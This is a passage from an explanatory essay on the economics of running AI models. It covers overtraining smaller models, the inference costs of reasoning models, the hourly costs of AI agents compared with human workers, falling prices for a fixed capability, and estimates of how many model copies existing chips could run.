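The case for smaller models is even stronger when measured in money, because each operation costs more when chips are used inefficiently. Sardana and colleagues considered a 70-billion-parameter model that processes 2 trillion tokens in use. It needs only 1.3% more compute than the most compute-efficient model of equal quality, but costs 36% more than the cheapest one.

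Overtraining a small model helps only if the model keeps learning. Sardana and colleagues discuss Harm de Vries's suggestion that a model below about 30% of the compute-optimal size could never catch up with a compute-optimal one, however long it trained. To look for such a limit, they trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling throughout, and average scores on a broad set of tests improved. But only the smallest model went up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the others stopped at 1,000 or fewer.

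In the experiments, longer training still improved the models, but by less than the 2022 formula predicted when the team fitted it only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter.

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimates that overtraining can cut inference compute per token about fivefold, in return for about 16 times the training compute, before the exchange becomes too unfavourable. The refitted constants give a similar result. A model a fifth of Chinchilla's size could match its loss with about 20 times the training compute, but it would need nearly 140 trillion tokens, almost half of Epoch AI's estimate of the usable stock of text.

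They also examined pruning, which means removing the least important parameters after training and then retraining the rest. In tests on image models, pruning reduced running costs by up to about tenfold. They cautioned that the savings from different methods don't simply multiply, because the methods often remove the same redundancy.

By the 3D rule, overtraining a model increases the number of copies that its training compute could run. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, and the same amount of compute could run about 143,000 copies of it for a year at 10 tokens per second. A compute-optimal model trained with that compute would have 230 billion parameters, and the developer could run only about 44,000 copies. The smaller model is slightly worse, but the developer can run more than three times as many copies of it.

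### Reasoning models and longer answers

Since late 2024, developers have also improved results by having models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's first such reasoning model was o1. The user or the company pays for every token in the chain.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that relying on longer chains of thought makes capable systems expensive to deploy. In the example he examined, reinforcement learning improved a model's answers somewhat even at the same length, but most of the gain came from chains of thought about 30 times longer. The extra training added only about 1% to the cost of training, but the longer answers multiplied the cost of every use by about 30.

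With a fixed amount of compute, using 30 times as many tokens per task means completing a thirtieth as many tasks. Chinchilla's 13,000 copies would complete only as many tasks as about 440 copies answering directly. The longer answers are better, which partly offsets the loss, but the copies still do less than the number of token streams suggests.

*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* applied the point to Karnofsky's scenario. A sudden population of hundreds of millions of human-level systems seems much less plausible if the first ones cost as much to run as the most expensive setting of OpenAI's o3, about $3,000 per task. ARC Prize, which runs the puzzle benchmark behind that figure, later raised its estimate for o3's cheaper setting from $20 to $200 per task. Ord presumed that the cost of the most expensive setting had also risen, to $30,000 per task.

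A reader of the post replied that running huge numbers of copies in parallel is a way to use more compute on a problem. The owner of a large cluster can run a few copies that think for a long time or many that think briefly. How much running many copies helps depends on whether people can divide the problem into parts or easily check many attempts at it.

Developers can also trade training compute against the compute used to run a model. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated in 2023 that 10 to 100 times more compute per answer could make up for about ten times less training compute on most language tasks. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* later compared this estimate with results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, models trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, or about 14 times as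 many. MIRI describes the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, though its token counts imply 1.2. The gap in compute may be smaller than the gap in tokens, because a model trained with less compute is usually smaller and uses less compute per token.

Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* notes that a company can get more output by running more copies of a model or by training a better one, but that one approach can replace the other only over a few orders of magnitude. On some tasks, even a billion copies of a weak model would not match a strong one.

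Ord expected running costs to keep rising with capability. OpenAI's charts showed scores on a competition mathematics exam rising from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more compute per answer. With 100 times more reinforcement learning, scores rose only from about 33% to 66%, so he calculated that going from 20% to 80% this way would take 10,000 times more. Once this training costs as much as pretraining, he argued, developers can't afford many more such increases, and further gains must come mainly from longer answers.

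Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, agrees that the gains came largely with longer outputs, but considers the 10,000-fold figure poorly supported because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of its original charts and the slopes rest on a few data points. Better algorithms can also change the slopes. In one study at much smaller scale, an improved training method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as a common older one.

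### Whether agents are getting more expensive

Ord also tried to compare the cost of AI agents with that of people. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), he used a METR chart showing the length of tasks each model can complete with a 50% success rate as spending on tokens increases. He divided the cost of an attempt by the time a person would need for the task, which gives the equivalent of an hourly wage.

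At their most economical, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $0.40 per hour and o3 about $40, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Ord found that hourly costs were much higher on the longest tasks a model could manage. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. On tasks of an hour and a half, the longest it could manage, o3 cost $350 per hour, nearly three times as much as the engineer, and failed half the time.

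Models that could do longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour. If that continued, the first agents able to do a week's work would be too expensive for most purposes, and people forecasting from METR's trend would expect practical effects too soon. Ord called the evidence moderate, partly because the chart covered few models and METR's prices for OpenAI's models seemed to be rough estimates.

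Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached the opposite conclusion. It found that agents had not become more expensive relative to people across successive frontier models, measured at each model's time limit. It also capped spending per task at a fixed fraction of what a person would cost. Even with a cap of one thirty-second, the length of task that models could complete doubled about every three months. The capped test is more direct because it removes the higher spending that Ord suspected of driving the trend. It suggests that agents have become more capable at a given relative cost, even if companies can still pay far more for the best results.

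### The falling price of a fixed capability

Ord compared models when they were new, but the price of matching their performance falls quickly afterwards. In its reply, Epoch AI estimates that it falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to solve the same share. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, equivalent to about fivefold in a year.

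Developers have lowered the cost of a given level of performance in several ways. They train smaller models to match older, larger ones, often by distillation. They have also taught models to reason more briefly, found ways to produce each token with less computation, and bought cheaper chips. At these rates, the 30-fold increase that Ord attributed to longer answers would disappear in one and a half to two years for any fixed level of performance.

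Other published rates are much higher. Epoch AI has also reported prices falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the performance level, and AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, used an average of about 50. The reply to Ord treats Epoch AI's older price data as poor evidence for this question because the data leave out reasoning models and may reflect models that had been tuned to particular tests or had seen the questions. The slower rate of 5 to 10 is therefore safer to use, though it has a similar weakness, since small distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in unfamiliar work. Below some size, a model may also be unable to act as a capable agent.

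The 2022 law explains only a small part of the decline. It cut the cost of running a model of GPT-3's quality by a factor of about four to six, according to the loss formula. That is at most about a year of progress at Epoch AI's rate.

### How many copies run at once

Epoch AI's study of Kimi K2.6 allows a direct estimate of how many copies existing chips can run. It covers Nvidia's Blackwell chips installed by the end of 2025, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The last column is calculated for copies that produce 10 tokens per second.

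| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Output tokens per second | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 2 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 600 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 50 million |

These numbers are on the scale Karnofsky imagined. They are far larger than the number of copies Kimi's training compute could run, because the world has far more chips than Moonshot used for training. However, many companies own those chips and also use them for other work, and Kimi K2.6 is not the human-level system in his scenario. Fewer copies of a larger model could run on the same chips.

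Actual use is also large. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens per second. If eight of every nine tokens are input, as Epoch AI assumes for Google, the output equals that of about 56 million copies. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to around a million output tokens per employee per day, or roughly the output of one copy running continuously for each employee.

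Chips are still scarce. Epoch AI expects the capacity to run a model of fixed size to grow about 3.4-fold a year, while demand, by its rough measures, has been growing about tenfold. Its *Data Insights* report somewhat faster growth for agents: the capacity to run them increased 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power increased 2.6-fold. If demand keeps outpacing supply, Epoch AI expects the best systems to become more expensive and ordinary users to move to smaller ones. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that developers were already complaining of usage limits.

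Much less public information exists on how many agents a laboratory runs at once. Ord describes two large groups of OpenAI agents, one of which had 1,200 members, all undergoing separate evaluations. That number is far smaller than Karnofsky's estimate, but it covers only agents under evaluation, so it is weak evidence about the total.

Forecasters expected that developers could run many copies of a model cheaply. This has been true of abilities that are a year or two old, but only partly true of the newest ones, because long reasoning and long contexts can make the first systems to reach a given level expensive to run. Karnofsky assumed that a developer could run a vast population of copies as soon as training ended. At recent prices, the population would probably be smaller at first, but it could then grow 5- to 10-fold a year on the same spending, and faster if the developer bought more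 chips.
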